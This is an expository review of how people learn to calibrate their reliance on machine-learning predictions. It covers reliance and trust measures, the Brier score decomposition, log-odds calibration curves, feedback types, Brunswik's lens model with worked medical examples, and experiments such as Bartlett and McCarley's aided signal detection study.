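# Training People to Calibrate Their Judgement Against Automated Predictions

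## What a person supervising a predictor must judge, and how calibration is measured

People increasingly make decisions with a machine-learning model's prediction in front of them. A loan officer sees an estimated chance of default, and a content reviewer sees a score for how likely a post is to break the rules. The person can accept the prediction, adjust it or overrule it. The automated system is the predictor, or the model. Older studies in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call it a decision aid. Since the early 1990s, researchers have run experiments on how people learn to follow a predictor when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, and on what feedback helps them learn. Much of the argument is about information on how the model weighs its inputs and information on where it errs.

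Suppose a doctor in a blood laboratory has to decide whether a white blood cell in a photograph is a blast, an immature cell that is evidence of cancer when there are too many in the blood. Next to the photograph, a model's output reads "86% probability of being a Blast". Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026) showed novices outputs like this in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*.

### Three judgements in one decision

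The doctor must estimate how likely the model is to be right about this cell. This may differ from the stated 86%, since a model's stated confidence can be higher or lower than its record supports. She must also estimate how likely she would be to get the cell right alone, then use both estimates and the consequences of a mistake to decide what to do. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts the influences on reliance the same way, into perceived correctness of the model, perceived correctness of oneself, and payoffs.

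Suppose the model is right on 94 cells in 100, the doctor alone is right on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The model is right and the doctor wrong on 0.94 × 0.30 = 28.2% of cells, and the reverse happens on 0.06 × 0.70 = 4.2%, so the model is right in 87% of their disagreements. To improve accuracy by overruling the model, the doctor needs to know more than the two average accuracies. The doctor needs information about the particular cell, such as a fault in the image or a cell type on which the model often fails.

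A doctor should intervene when the probability that a cell is a blast, *p*, exceeds a threshold, *t*, set by how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the version Hegeman and colleagues work out, intervening gains 1 − *t* if the cell is a blast and loses *t* if it is harmless, and doing nothing gains nothing. Intervening is therefore worth *p*(1 − *t*) − (1 − *p*)*t* = *p* − *t* on average, which is positive when *p* exceeds *t*. Where a missed cancer is much worse than a needless second test, *t* might be 0.25. A doctor's private estimate of 40% and a model's 86% then both favour intervening, and the difference between them matters only for thresholds between 0.40 and 0.86.

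The first two judgements are probabilities, and a set of probabilities can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. When a calibrated judge gives cases a 70% probability of being true, 70% of them turn out true. Discrimination, which forecasters call resolution, is the ability to give different probabilities to cases that turn out differently. According to Hegeman and colleagues, people's most common calibration fault is over-extremity, which means stating probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than their discrimination warrants.

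### Reliance, and why trust, agreement and accuracy are different things

Reliance is how far the doctor's final judgement follows the model. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. These terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and the two do not always match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe people who have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Others rely on a system to save time. A trust questionnaire would misjudge how much either group relies on the system.

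Agreement rates are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are, and the joint accuracy of person and model is closer to what an employer wants, but neither shows whether a person can tell good advice from bad. For example, three people might use a model that is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. Ana accepts every prediction and gets 80 right. Ben overrules 20 predictions, 10 wrong and 10 right, and also gets 80. Chloe overrules exactly the 20 wrong predictions and gets 100. Ana and Ben have the same accuracy, and Ben and Chloe have the same agreement rate, so neither measure alone distinguishes all three. They might also all tick the same box on a trust scale.

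Agreement is also a weak measure of reliance because someone who would have given the same answer anyway has not relied on the prediction. Many experimenters therefore collect an initial judgement, show the prediction, and then collect a final judgement. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequence. For yes-or-no answers, the experimenter can compute the switch fraction, which is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the model's answer. For numerical answers, the experimenter can compute the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moves divided by the distance between their initial answer and the advice. A doctor who goes from 40% to 63% after seeing a prediction of 86% has a weight of advice of 0.5.

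Researchers disagree about what to call the result even when both judgements are recorded. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compares three vocabularies. When a person starts wrong, receives correct advice and ends right, the traditional label is "appropriate reliance". A second school calls this "correct AI reliance", and a third, which studies how technology dominates decisions, calls it "beneficial over-reliance". The second school's two rates are the most useful for training. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the right answer when they started wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their answer when they started right and the model was wrong. Ana's relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero.

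All of these labels depend on hindsight. If the doctor cannot tell which 6 of the model's 100 answers are wrong, her best policy is to follow it every time, yet an experimenter will still count 6 acts of over-reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) instead compares people with the best performance attainable from the information they had. It divides the shortfall into a loss from relying too much or too little and a loss from failing to tell cases apart. In practice, reducing one loss will probably affect the other too. The division still matters for training, because general advice to trust the model less cannot help a person whose problem is telling cases apart.

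Most older research in this area measured trust. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, screened more than 1,000 papers and kept 96, the earliest from 1992, that tried to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. The most common method was to give people a more reliable and a less reliable system and test whether their trust ratings differed. A difference shows that people can rank the two systems, but not whether they trust either one too much. For example, people could give average ratings of 6 and 5 out of 7 to systems that are right 90% and 60% of the time, and still trust the worse system far too much.

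Some of the 96 papers correlated trust with reliability instead. This comes closer to measuring calibration, but the correlation can be high even when a person's trust changes far too much with each change in reliability. Eighteen papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, Jensen and colleagues had participants look for dangerous vehicles in a set of images, which they could check themselves or hand to an automated aid. The experimenters used the aid's reliability to define how many images participants should ideally hand over, so that handing over 18 counted as over-trust and 10 as under-trust. Wischnewski and colleagues call such measures straightforward, but feasible only where people are free to reject the system's output, and they caution that people may delegate just to save themselves work.

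The survey also shows that the evidence was narrow. The 96 papers contained 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field study. Two papers concerned medicine, and few authors recruited experts, even for expert tasks such as baggage screening. Raees and Papangelis reviewed work up to 2025, including only studies with behavioural measures of appropriate reliance, and found that 20 of the 22 used novices. The shortage of experts is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to train doctors or loan officers.

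### Scoring stated probabilities

A user's stated probability that the model is right can be compared directly with the model's accuracy, whereas a trust rating has no unit in common with it. If a user gives the model a 90% chance of being right, and it is right in 70% of such cases, the user's estimate is 20 percentage points too high.

The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25. The score is strictly proper. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that this means a person's expected score gets worse if they state any probability other than the one they believe.

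The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the score. Sort the cases into groups by stated probability. In group *k* let $p_k$ be the stated probability, $q_k$ the frequency with which the event happened, and $w_k$ the group's share of all cases; let $\bar y$ be the overall frequency. The average score within a group is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

The first term on the right is the squared gap between what the person said and what happened. The second remains even for someone who states $q_k$ exactly. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ minus the spread of the group frequencies around $\bar y$, which gives

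$$\text{Brier}=E-R+U.$$

Here $E=\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$ is the reliability error, $R=\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$ is the resolution, and $U=\bar y(1-\bar y)$ is the uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on how often the event happens. Resolution is discrimination, and more of it lowers the score. Reliability error is calibration error. Most authors call it "reliability", which is confusing because low values are good and because the word also means how often a machine is right.

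Suppose a user judges a model on 200 cases. On 100 of them, the user gives the model a 90% chance of being right, and it is right 70 times. On the other 100, the user gives it a 60% chance, and it is right 50 times. The model is right on 60% of all cases, so uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.240. Reliability error is ½(0.20)² + ½(0.10)² = 0.025, and resolution is ½(0.10)² + ½(0.10)² = 0.010. The table compares this user with two others who judge the same cases.

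| What the user says | Reliability error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on one group, 60% on the other | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.255 |
| 70% and 50%, the true rates | 0 | 0.010 | 0.240 | 0.230 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The user who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. This user scores only 0.015 better than the first user, who has noticed which cases are better bets. A set of forecasts is useful in Murphy's sense only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error, and the first user's forecasts fail that test. *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* points out that these parts are also differences between scores. Correcting the first user's numbers to the true group rates lowers the score from 0.255 to 0.230, and the difference of 0.025 is the reliability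 error. Replacing the group rates with the overall rate raises the score to 0.240, and the difference of 0.010 is the resolution.

Zhu and Ebert, who write about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can always repair reliability afterwards but can never improve resolution. Feedback such as "when you say 90%, the model is right 70% of the time" can therefore lower the first user's score by at most 0.025. Perfect discrimination would remove the whole 0.240 of uncertainty, but the user would need new information about individual cases to achieve it.

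How much a calibration error harms decisions depends on how accurate the user is without the model. Suppose the user follows the model whenever its stated chance of being right is higher than their own. If the user alone is right on 65% of cases in both groups, the over-confident 90% and 60% lead to the same choices as the true 70% and 50%, and the user follows the model in the first group and ignores it in the second. If the user alone is right on 80% of cases, the inflated 90% leads them to follow the model where it is right only 70% of the time, and they lose 10 correct answers in that group of 100.

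Resolution also loses information, because it reduces a whole distribution of probabilities to one number. Two perfectly calibrated judges can have the same resolution, yet which is more useful can depend on the costs of error. Hegeman and colleagues compare two such judges. The first gives a probability of 0% on a sixth of cases, 50% on two thirds and 100% on a sixth. The second gives about 21% on half the cases and 79% on the rest. Under the payoffs described earlier, the first is worth more at a threshold of 0.25 (0.292 against 0.269) and the second at 0.5 (0.144 against 0.083).

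Many machine-learning papers report expected calibration error instead of the Brier components. It is the average absolute gap between stated probability and observed frequency, each group counting in proportion to its size:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_k w_k\,|p_k-q_k|.$$

In the worked example, the measure is ½(0.20) + ½(0.10) = 0.15, an average error of 15 points. The user who always says 60% gets zero, the best possible score, so the measure does not measure discrimination. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) adapt it to people who only answer "correct" or "wrong" about a model. They group cases by the confidence the model displays, then compare how often people believed the model with how often it was right.

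Any such measure needs many cases. With ten cases in a group and a true rate of 70%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 14 percentage points. Hegeman and colleagues say that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more trials. The grouping also affects the result, because people round to multiples of 5 or 10 and moving a boundary can shift many answers at once. Hegeman's team averaged over two ways of drawing the boundaries.

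### The linear-in-log-odds curve

Both calibration measures give the size of an error without its shape. A person may be too certain in both directions, or simply too favourable to the model. To separate these faults, several experimenters fit a linear-in-log-odds curve. The log odds of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*): zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90%, about −2.2 at 10%. The curve makes the log odds of the true frequency a straight-line function of the log odds of the stated probability:

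$$\text{logit}(q)=\alpha\,\text{logit}(p)+\beta.$$

A perfectly calibrated person has a slope α of 1 and an intercept β of 0. A slope between 0 and 1 means the person's probabilities are too extreme, since the true frequencies lie closer to the middle. A slope above 1 means they are too cautious, and a slope of 0 means they carry no information. The intercept measures bias. If it is below zero, the probabilities are too high across the scale, and if it is above zero, they are too low.

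For the user who said 90% and 60% where the truth was 70% and 50%, the slope is 0.47 and the intercept is −0.19, so the user's probabilities are too extreme and also somewhat too favourable to the model. The curve also covers probabilities the user never stated. A 95% from this user would correspond to an actual probability of about 77%, and a 50% to about 45%. This is only an illustration, because two points determine a line exactly. With real data, the line is fitted by logistic regression over many judgements.

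Li and Steyvers use the same equation to describe how a person interprets a model's confidence display. The input is the confidence that the model shows, and the output is the accuracy that the person believes it has. The intercept represents baseline trust, and the slope represents sensitivity to the display. A negative slope means that the person takes high confidence as a sign of a mistake. A slope of 0.5 means that the person discounts the displayed confidence, which is sensible if the model is over-confident, whereas in Hegeman's version it means that the person states too much certainty.

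### The kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback is the correct answer, shown after each case. Performance feedback summarises how accurate or well calibrated someone's past judgements were. Cognitive feedback describes how cues, judgements and outcomes are related. A cue is a piece of information, such as the size of a cell's nucleus, that a person or model uses to judge something they cannot observe directly. The term "cognitive feedback" comes from research on the lens model, a statistical description of judgement, and covers three parts that a trainer can give separately. Task information describes how the cues relate to the outcome, cognitive information describes how a judge uses the cues, and functional validity information describes how well the judgements match the outcomes.

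Weight information describes how the predictor combines its inputs, and error information describes how often, where or by how much it is wrong. The screens below are for the doctor in the blood laboratory. The first follows the display in Hegeman's experiment, and the rest are invented. The weight screen assumes a model that uses a few measured features, because a neural network that takes raw images as input has no short list of weights to show.

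| Feedback | Example screen |
|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "True cell type: Non-Blast", beside the doctor's own answer |
| Performance feedback | "You said 90% on 100 cells. 70 of them were blasts." |
| Cognitive feedback: task information | "Nucleus size correlates 0.6 with the true cell type, staining 0.1." |
| Cognitive feedback: cognitive information | "Your answers correlate 0.2 with nucleus size, staining 0.5." |
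| Cognitive feedback: functional validity information | "Your answers correlate 0.4 with the true cell type." |
| Weight information | "The model gives nucleus size 60% of the weight, texture 30%, staining 10%." |
| Error information | "The model is wrong on 6 cells in 100, and on 20 in 100 when the image is blurred." |

Experimenters can use the same label for very different information. Hegeman's participants received performance feedback after every 50 cells. It showed the chance of a $4 bonus that their average Brier score would have earned them. This figure mixes calibration with discrimination, so a participant who saw a low one could not tell whether to state less certainty or examine the cells more carefully. Participants had also read beforehand that the model was about 94% accurate on similar images. This is error information too, but it is very coarse because the figure is the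 same for every cell.

Wischnewski and colleagues draw a related distinction between interventions that inform people about a system's performance and those that explain its process. They say the difficulty with the second kind is that users must estimate how well the system works from an account of how it works. A doctor who reads that the model puts 60% of its weight on nucleus size still has to know whether nucleus size deserves that much weight, and for which cells it is misleading. She can skip that step if she has error information, but this covers only the categories somebody has thought to tabulate, and somebody must first find out the true answers.

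## The lens model: what weights and errors can each tell a user

To judge a model's weights, a user has to compare them with how the inputs relate to the truth. Psychologists have had a method for this comparison, the lens model, since the 1950s.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik developed the lens model to describe how people estimate things they cannot observe directly. The model places the truth, which psychologists call the criterion, on one side of a lens and the person's judgement on the other. The lens consists of cues, and the person sees the truth only through these. In the Brunswik Society's (2025) example of weather forecasting, every cue is an imperfect indicator of the weather to come. Brunswik called the strength of a cue's relation to the truth its ecological validity, and the strength of its relation to the judgement its utilisation. People judge well when they rely most on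 the most valid cues.

Brunswik's student Kenneth Hammond first used the lens model outside the study of perception in a 1955 paper on clinical judgement. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes the paper's main experiment, which Hammond's student Todd ran. Ten clinicians estimated the IQs of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between estimates and measured IQ was 0.47, and it rose to 0.64 when the clinicians could also read a record of what the patients had said. Using the four most valid cues, Hammond fitted one regression to the patients' IQs and another to each clinician's estimates. Some clinicians were using cues unrelated to IQ, while others neglected good ones.

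Hammond also fitted a regression to each clinician's estimates for 39 patients and used it to predict that clinician's estimates for the other 39. The median correlation between the predicted and actual estimates was 0.85. A few weights therefore described a clinician's estimates well, although a clinician with worthless weights could have been just as easy to describe. Todd's clinicians could not accurately report their own weights. A linear computer model's weights are easier to study because anyone with access to the model can read them exactly.

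### The lens model equation

Hammond and his colleagues turned the lens into an equation in 1964, and Tucker simplified it the same year. The derivation is short. Take many cases, and rescale the true values and the judgements so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then regress both on the same cues. Each regression splits its variable into a fitted part, which is a weighted sum of the cues, and a remainder. The remainders are uncorrelated with the cues, so the truth and the judgement can be correlated in only two ways: through their fitted parts or through their remainders. Adding the two contributions gives

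$$r_a=G\,R_e\,R_s+C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\sqrt{1-R_s^2}.$$

- $r_a$ is achievement, the correlation between judgements and true values.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the task. It is the correlation between the truth and the best weighted sum of the cues.
- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency. It is the correlation between the judgements and the weighted sum that best reproduces them, and it falls when the judge treats similar cases differently.
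- $G$ is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is 1 when the judge's weights are in the same proportions as the best weights.
- $C$ is the correlation between the remainders. It is above zero when the judge makes good use of something the regressions left out, such as a curved relation, a combination of cues, or a cue the experimenter did not measure.

Suppose a doctor has a matching of 0.9 and a consistency of 0.7 on a task with a predictability of 0.8, and *C* is zero. Her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. Perfect weights would raise it only to 0.56, perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72, and both together would raise it to 0.8. Dhami and Mumpower describe predictability as an upper limit on achievement, which is right as long as *C* is zero, but a judge who sees something the regressions don't capture can exceed it.

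Hammond's group first used the equation on a study in which three groups of clinicians, from naive to sophisticated, had predicted the IQs of 30 patients from ten Rorschach cues. The study's original conclusion was that experience did not help. The equation showed that the groups were about equally consistent, but that matching was better in the more experienced groups.

The working paper *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected lens-model statistics from 259 tasks in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgements. On average, achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80, predictability 0.79 and *C* only 0.05. The published version (2008) covers 249 tasks, for which Dhami and Mumpower report a mean achievement of 0.56.

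On these averages, people lose about as much through inconsistency as through poor weights. Karelaia and Hogarth estimate that bootstrapping, which replaces each person with a formula that applies that person's own weights every time, would have raised mean achievement from 0.55 to 0.64. An automated predictor that always gives the same output for the same inputs has the same advantage in consistency, even if its weights are no better than a person's. Matching also varied with the number of cues, averaging 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more.

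The averages cover a very wide range of results. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) includes a study in which three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The correlation between their ratings and how long the patients lived was almost exactly zero. At the other extreme, students who forecast sales figures reached a correlation of 0.98. Kaufmann and colleagues object that earlier meta-analyses did not correct for measurement error, and their own corrections raised the estimates. The averages above are therefore better for comparing the components than for measuring how well people judge.

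### The predictor as a second judge

In the 1960s Hammond added a second person to the lens, so that two judges faced the same task and the same cues. Later work extended this to any number of judges, and the result is the n-system lens model. The equation applies to every pair. For a person *P* and a model *M*, the correlation between their judgements is

$$r_{PM}=G_{PM}\,R_P\,R_M+C_{PM}\sqrt{1-R_P^2}\sqrt{1-R_M^2}.$$

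Here $R_P$ and $R_M$ are the consistencies of the person and the model, and $G_{PM}$ compares their weights. The truth does not appear in this equation. Two further equations, one for each judge, relate the judgements to the truth. *Measuring the fit between human judgments and automated alerting algorithms* (2003) applied the n-system model to aircraft collision warnings. Bass and Pritchett used the lens model in *Human-Automated Judge Learning* to study how people learn to predict an automated judge.

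How often a person agrees with a model doesn't reliably show whether they weight the cues in the same way. Suppose cells with a large nucleus usually have a coarse texture as well. A doctor who looks only at size will agree with a model that uses only texture on most cells, and will be surprised by the cells that have only one of the two features. Dhami and Mumpower call this false agreement. False disagreement comes from inconsistency. A doctor with exactly the model's weights but a consistency of 0.8 would have a correlation of only 0.8 with a perfectly consistent linear model, so she would sometimes overrule it only because of random variation in her own judgement. Berndt Brehmer found something similar when he paired people who weighted the cues in conflicting ways. Their weights became more alike over a series of cases, but they kept disagreeing because each person also became less consistent.

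In work on pairs of judges, Hammond distinguished learning *about* the other judge, or learning to predict that judge's answers, from learning *from* the other judge, or getting better at the task. Showing users a model's weights helps most directly with learning about the model, but only to the extent that the model follows those weights. If the scores from a simple list of weights have a correlation of 0.8 with a neural network's output, a user who applies the list perfectly will predict that output with a correlation of 0.8.

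A model's weights and error rate correspond to two parts of cognitive feedback. The weights are cognitive information about the model's judgements, whereas experimenters have usually given people cognitive information about their own. The error rate is functional validity information about the model. Neither contains task information, because neither shows how the cues relate to the truth.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that task information improved learning, but found no evidence that telling people about their own weights did. Balzer and colleagues had reached a similar view in a 1989 review, before they tested the components separately. The benefit of task information in this older research is therefore not evidence that users will gain from seeing a model's weights.

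A user can learn about the task indirectly from a model's weights, because developers usually fit them to past outcomes, which makes them estimates of how the cues relate to the truth. This works only if the fit is good, and the user needs error information to know that. The user also needs to know why a cue is missing. Its absence is useful evidence about the task if the developers tested it and dropped it because it did not help, but not if they never had the data. A display that shows only the final weights looks the same in both cases.

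### A model that leaves out one cue

Suppose a doctor wants to estimate how severe a patient's illness will become. There are three cues: *a* and *b* are laboratory measurements, and *c* is how ill the patient looks. The cues are uncorrelated, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The truth is

$$y=0.6a+0.5b+0.4c+\text{noise},$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.23. The variance of the truth is then 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.23 = 1. The model has only the laboratory measurements and predicts 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*. The doctor sees the prediction and also sees the patient.

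The task's predictability is √0.77 = 0.88. The model is perfectly consistent, and its matching is √(0.61/0.77) = 0.89, so its achievement is 0.89 × 0.88 × 1 = 0.78. Its error is 0.4*c* plus the noise, which has a variance of 0.16 + 0.23 = 0.39. Its typical error (the standard deviation of its errors) is therefore √0.39 = 0.62.

If the doctor sees the model's weights, she learns that the model doesn't use *c*, but not whether it should, because the weights would be the same if *c* were worthless. An overall error figure, such as a typical error of 0.62, helps her judge how far to trust the prediction, but she can't tell from it whether this patient's prediction is too high or too low.

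Giving her both the weights and the typical error does not solve the problem. In a hypothetical second hospital, a patient's appearance is irrelevant and the noise has a variance of 0.39. The model has the same weights there, with the same typical error of 0.62 and achievement of 0.78. A doctor with both pieces of information still could not tell which hospital she was in, although she should adjust for *c* in the first and leave the prediction alone in the second.

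Breaking the errors down by *c* does separate the two hospitals. In her hospital, the truth averages 0.4 above the prediction for patients who look one standard deviation more ill than average, and 0.4 below it for those who look one standard deviation less ill. If she adds 0.4*c* to each prediction, only the noise is left, so the typical error falls to 0.48 and achievement rises to 0.88. She could reach the same correction from the weights plus one piece of task information, the correlation of 0.4 between *c* and the truth.

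| What the doctor has besides the prediction | What she can do | Best achievement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | See that *c* is missing, but not whether it matters | 0.78 |
| The overall error | Judge how far to trust the model | 0.78 |
| The weights and the overall error | Still not tell whether to use *c* | 0.78 |
| Average error, with its direction, for each value of *c* | Add 0.4*c* | 0.88 |
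| The weights and the validity of *c* | Add 0.4*c* | 0.88 |

Even a crude breakdown helps. If *c* is normally distributed, a two-row table would show that predictions are on average 0.32 too low for patients who look more ill than average and 0.32 too high for the rest. A doctor who makes only these two corrections reaches 0.84, which captures about two thirds of the possible gain.

But the table has to use the right cue and give the direction of the errors. If it sorts the errors by *a*, the average error is zero at every value of *a* and the doctor learns nothing. If it gives only the size of the errors for each value of *c*, she finds a typical error of 0.48 for patients of average appearance and 0.93 for those two standard deviations above or below average. She then knows when to be wary of the model, but not whether to raise or lower its prediction.

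#### What the example assumes

The doctor has to be able to see *c*. If she works from the laboratory results alone, even a perfect breakdown by *c* leaves her at 0.78. She also has to apply the correction consistently. If she adds 0.4*c* on average, but with random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.4, the typical error rises back to 0.62, which is no better than accepting the predictions.

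The relations also have to be linear. Suppose the patient's appearance mattered only in combination with the first laboratory measurement, so that the missing term was 0.4 × *a* × *c*. The errors would then average zero at every value of *c*, and *c* would have no correlation with the truth. Neither kind of feedback would reveal the missing term, which would show up only in a table that sorted the errors by *a* and *c* together.

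Stability matters because both the task and the model can change. Suppose the developers retrain the model so that it gives *c* its proper weight, and its typical error without the doctor's adjustment is 0.48. A doctor who keeps adding 0.4*c* counts the patient's appearance twice and pushes the error back up to 0.62. People's own weights change too. In *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained*, Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber (2026) criticise the lens model equation for fitting one fixed set of weights to a whole series of judgements, because people use cues differently as they learn. A user's average weights over a training session can therefore be a poor guide to how the user weights the cues by the end of it.

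Correlated cues cause trouble mainly for the doctor who relies on weights and validities. In the hospital where appearance is irrelevant, if *c* has a correlation of 0.5 with *a*, it also has a correlation of 0.3 with the truth, purely because sicker-looking patients tend to have worse laboratory results. A doctor who learns that *c* has a validity of 0.3 and that the model omits it may add 0.3*c*. The model already includes that information through *a*, so her typical error rises from 0.62 to 0.69. A table of the model's errors grouped by *c* would have shown an average of zero in every row, giving her no reason to make the correction. To avoid the same mistake using task information, she would need to know what *c* adds once *a* and *b* are known.

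### Mixing two complete judgements

Doctors rarely have a correction as neat as "add 0.4*c*". More often they form a judgement of their own and then have to decide how much weight to give the model's. The best mix depends on how large each judge's errors are and on how far the errors coincide. Let the typical errors of the person and the model be $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_M$, let the correlation between their errors be $\rho$, and assume that both sets of errors average zero. The share of the weight that should go to the model is

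$$w_M=\frac{\sigma_P^2-\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_M}{\sigma_P^2+\sigma_M^2-2\rho\,\sigma_P\sigma_M}.$$

When the errors are uncorrelated, this weights each judge in inverse proportion to its squared error. As the correlation rises, the more accurate judge gets more weight. If the model is more accurate than the person, the person's weight reaches zero when $\rho=\sigma_M/\sigma_P$.

The table applies the formula to three doctors in the original example, each of whom gives the cues she uses their correct weights.

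| Cues the doctor uses | Her typical error alone | Correlation with the model's errors | Best weight on the model | Typical error of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* and *c* | 0.69 | 0.53 | 61% | 0.57 |
| *a* only | 0.80 | 0.78 | 100% | 0.62 |
| *c* only | 0.92 | 0.40 | 79% | 0.60 |

The doctor who uses only *a* is much more accurate than the one who uses only *c*, but she adds nothing to the model, which already uses *a*. The doctor who uses only *c* can still reduce the model's error of 0.62. Anyone choosing between them by average accuracy would therefore choose the less useful one. Averaging a doctor's prediction with the model's is also less accurate than correcting the model's prediction. The doctor who uses *a* and *c* gets the error down to 0.57 with the best possible weighted average, but she would reach 0.48 if she kept the model's prediction whole and added only what it lacks.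 Averaging reduces the weight on *b*, which she neglects, and on *c*, which the model does not have.

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) measured how close people come to the best mix of their own judgement and an automated aid's when the answer is one of two categories. People recruited at Flinders University in Australia looked at images of random dots and said whether each was mostly orange or mostly blue. The task was hard because the true proportions were 52 to 48. The aid gave its answer before each image appeared. Participants read beforehand that it was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every image whether their own answer had been correct. The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 participants, each of whom judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, after practising both.

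Bartlett and McCarley scored performance by sensitivity, written *d′*. This is the distance, in standard deviations, between the evidence a judge gets from orange images and the evidence the same judge gets from blue ones. A *d′* of 0 is chance. The aid had a *d′* of 3, and participants alone had a little over 2. If two judges have unrelated errors, the best combination of their evidence has a sensitivity of

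$$d'_{\text{best}}=\sqrt{d_P'^2+d_M'^2},$$

which comes to about 3.7 here, or roughly 97% correct.

The participants did not get near this. On their own, they were right on about 84% of images, and with the aid they were right on about 90%. They would have scored 93% by copying the aid every time. The next table compares their sensitivity with what they would have achieved using various strategies. A positive number means they would have done better with that strategy.

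| Strategy | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight both sets of evidence by sensitivity | +1.06 | +0.98 | +0.97 |
| Weight both sets of evidence equally | +0.97 | +0.90 | +0.88 |
| Demand the right amount of extra evidence before overruling the aid | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.66 |
| Leave every decision to the more sensitive judge | +0.37 | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| Copy the aid on a random 93% of images | +0.16 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
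| Toss a coin whenever the two disagree | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

The strategy in the third row needs only the aid's yes-or-no answer. If orange and blue images are equally common and the aid's answer is orange, the odds are 93 to 7 that it is right. The participant should therefore answer blue only if the evidence in the image favours blue by more than about 13 to 1. Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but less than this rule requires, so they overruled it on evidence that was too weak. Their sensitivity was closest to that of someone who copies the aid on a random 93% of images. But such a person would have leaned towards the aid much more than they did, so the experiments do not establish which strategy they used.

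More information from the aid did not help. In the first and third experiments, the aid gave a number with each answer, as in "Orange 2.14", with higher numbers meaning it was more likely to be right. In the second, it gave only the colour. The aid raised sensitivity by 0.48 and 0.58 with the number, and by 0.55 without it. The experimenters did not tell participants what chance of being right each number represented, so participants would have had to learn this from the outcomes. The third experiment also awarded five points for each correct answer and deducted five for each mistake, but participants still fell about as far short of the best mix.

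Bartlett and McCarley's participants had an accurate overall error rate for the aid, immediate outcome feedback and a task in which only one kind of evidence mattered, yet most of them would have done better by accepting the aid's answers. They practised with the aid on only 50 images before the test. The aid's errors were also unrelated to theirs, because the experimenters generated its evidence at random. A doctor and a model that work from the same blurred photograph will often be wrong about the same cells. The doctor can then catch fewer of the model's mistakes, and even the best combination of their judgements improves less on the model's answer alone.

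## Experiments on feedback to people judging without a machine

Bartlett and McCarley's participants saw the correct answer after every image, yet they still combined their own judgement poorly with the aid's. In the 1960s, psychologists had run experiments in which people judged from a few cues without a machine, and found that people can learn surprisingly little from correct answers. They then tested what else a trainer could show.

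### The learning task

Most of these experiments use multiple-cue probability learning. On each trial, the participant sees the values of some cues and predicts an outcome, and in most versions then sees the true outcome. The experimenter sets how strongly each cue relates to the outcome and usually adds random error, so no rule is always right. After a block of trials, the experimenter may also show cognitive feedback.

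*The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972) describes a simple version with 972 students at Indiana University. A screen showed a square or a triangle built from vertical or horizontal bars, and the student had three seconds to type a left or right arrow. The correct arrow then appeared for two seconds beside the figure and the student's answer, and the next of the 300 trials began almost at once. In one of the two tasks, one cue was useless and the other had a correlation of about 0.6 with the correct arrow. If both values of the useful cue were equally common, a student who always followed it would have been right on 80% of trials.

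In 1965 Hammond and Summers asked people to predict a number from two cues, one with a linear relation to the answer and one with a curved relation. They told one group nothing about the task in advance, told another that it contained both kinds of relation, and told a third which cue had which relation. All three groups improved over five blocks of 20 trials. Dhami and Mumpower report that the third group reached the highest achievement and was the most likely to learn to use the curved cue.

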